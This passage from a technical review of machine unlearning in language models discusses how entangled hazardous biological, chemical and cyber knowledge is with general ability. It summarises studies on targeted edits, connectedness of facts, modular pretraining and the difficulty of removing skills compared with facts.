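Developers train most models without SGTM, so the practical question is how entangled unwanted knowledge is in those models. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, estimated this for hazardous biological, chemical and cybersecurity knowledge in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

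They paired each question about hazardous knowledge with a harmless question on the same topic and recorded the model's activity on both. They then found the eight directions that best captured the differences in activity within each pair, which accounted for about 76% of the variation in these differences. They also used harmless text to find up to 64 directions that captured most of the model's ordinary activity at the same place.

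Their normalised overlap compares the two sets:

overlap = average of cos² θ over the targeted directions

Each θ is a principal angle, the angle between a direction in one set and its closest match in the other, after pairing off the directions one by one. The overlap is 0 if the sets are perpendicular and 1 if the targeted directions lie entirely within the span of the general ones. With two targeted directions, one at 90° to the general set and one at 45°, the overlap would be (0 + 0.5)/2, or 0.25.

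The measured overlap between the targeted and general directions was 0.19 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model and the subject. In Qwen3-8B, where the activity has 4,096 dimensions, random directions would have an overlap of at most 64/4,096, or about 0.016. The targeted directions are therefore mostly separate from the general ones, but share much more with them than random directions would.

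The comparison method probably understates the overlap for the knowledge as a whole. Both questions in a pair concern the same topic, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the ordinary science they share. The remainder may partly represent whether a question is hazardous, which could be easier to separate than the chemistry or biology needed to answer it.

The parts of the model that mattered for these questions were only moderately concentrated. In patching experiments, the top 20% of modules accounted for 47–58% of the total effect. Das and Roy used these results to design an edit that changes only a small fraction of the weights and avoids the general directions. They compared it with gradient ascent on the whole model, which simply trains the model to do worse on the unwanted questions:

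| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy on hazardous questions | General ability kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.1% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent on the whole model | 39.8% | 87.4% |
| Targeted edit | 38.9% | 95.8% |

The other two models showed a similar gain, but most of it seems to come from limiting which weights change, not from avoiding shared directions. Das and Roy compared two versions of the targeted edit at about 43% accuracy on the hazardous questions. The one that avoided the general directions kept 95.7% of general ability, and the other kept 94.8%. The difference grew when they removed more of the knowledge. The general ability score is an average over five tests, so it could hide a large loss in one. Guessing would score about 25% on the hazardous questions, so the edited model probably still has some of the knowledge.

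### Connected facts can be harder or easier to remove

A fact that shares structure with many others might take more effort to remove, or the same effort might destroy it more thoroughly. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, found signs of both. Before and after unlearning, they asked four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters about the Harry Potter novels and about US senators from 2000 to 2010.

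They estimated connectedness from text, without looking inside the models. For each subject, they built a network that links names appearing together in the books or in Wikipedia articles. Each question's score depends on the names it contains:

score = sum over names of (times mentioned × 0.85 to the power of the number of links to the nearest prominent name)

A prominent name adds 1 per mention, and a name two links away adds about 0.72.

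Before unlearning, models were more likely to answer the high-scoring questions correctly, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. One unlearning method, WHP, retrains the model to give generic continuations in place of the facts. After WHP, the correlations fell to 0.16–0.33, so well-connected facts were still more likely to remain than others. The other method, GA+KL, directly lowers the probability of the facts while penalising changes to other outputs. After GA+KL, the correlations were negative for both subjects in all four models, at −0.14 to −0.25, so well-connected facts were less likely to remain than others.

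Shah and colleagues suggest that WHP hides the facts but leaves the routes to them intact. GA+KL suppresses many facts in turn, and a well-connected fact relies on weights it shares with many of the others, so the method damages those weights repeatedly. This would also help explain why entanglement mattered so much under Weighted Gradient Ascent, which works similarly. If the shared weights also support knowledge that the developer wants to keep, the damage would spread to that knowledge too.

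The evidence for this mechanism is indirect, because Shah and colleagues didn't measure which weights the facts share. After GA+KL, the correlations account for only about 2–6% of the variation in whether a fact survives. Questions with more names also tend to have higher scores, so the score may partly reflect how many clues the question gives.

### Whether facts separate more easily than skills

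Biology articles on Wikipedia consist largely of facts, which may be easier to separate than skills because fewer kinds of text need them. Experiments that leave subjects out of training give this some support. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained small models on children's stories and left out certain themes. A model that had never seen a story about a deadline predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model did after 65% of its training. On Wikipedia, the model that had seen no biology articles was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with about 5% of the computing power. These figures are only roughly comparable because the two teams calculated them differently. But the difference is plausible, since a story about a deadline mostly requires the same language and storytelling as other stories, while a biology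 article requires names and facts that seldom appear elsewhere.

Roland and colleagues also built removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting a module had nearly the same effect as leaving its subject out of training. They tested models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that both methods removed the subject more effectively in larger models, while the models' remaining knowledge stayed close to that of an ordinary model. The researchers suspect that small models improve on specialist text mostly by learning general language, while larger ones learn more about the subject itself. If so, specialist facts should become easier to separate as models grow. They warn that clean separation may be impossible for abilities that overlap heavily. Their main results average over all four modules, so they don't show whether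 Lisp, which is closer to a skill, was harder to separate than virology.

The edit that removed recitation doesn't settle the question either, because it damaged arithmetic as well as factual recall. But Spanish did separate well in a 64-million-parameter model that Shilov and colleagues trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They reserved part of the model for Spanish, but left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled, so that this text could train the whole model. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens. But Spanish is easy to recognise, and the model could learn storytelling from the English versions of the same stories.

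A more general skill is harder to tie to particular training examples. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, discuss a model trained on worked mathematical solutions that its developer must later remove. The model might stop reproducing those solutions but still use the reasoning it learned from them to solve other problems. Yoon and colleagues argue that the removal is complete only if the model behaves like one that never saw the solutions. A model that met this standard would still be able to reason mathematically if it could have learned to do so from the rest of its training text.

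Labelling is another obstacle for methods like SGTM. A classifier can mark an article as biology, but no topic label would mark every text that requires addition, and even a journal citation can require it. Absorption might route some of the unlabelled examples to the reserved part, but none of these researchers tried it with a subskill used in so many kinds of text.
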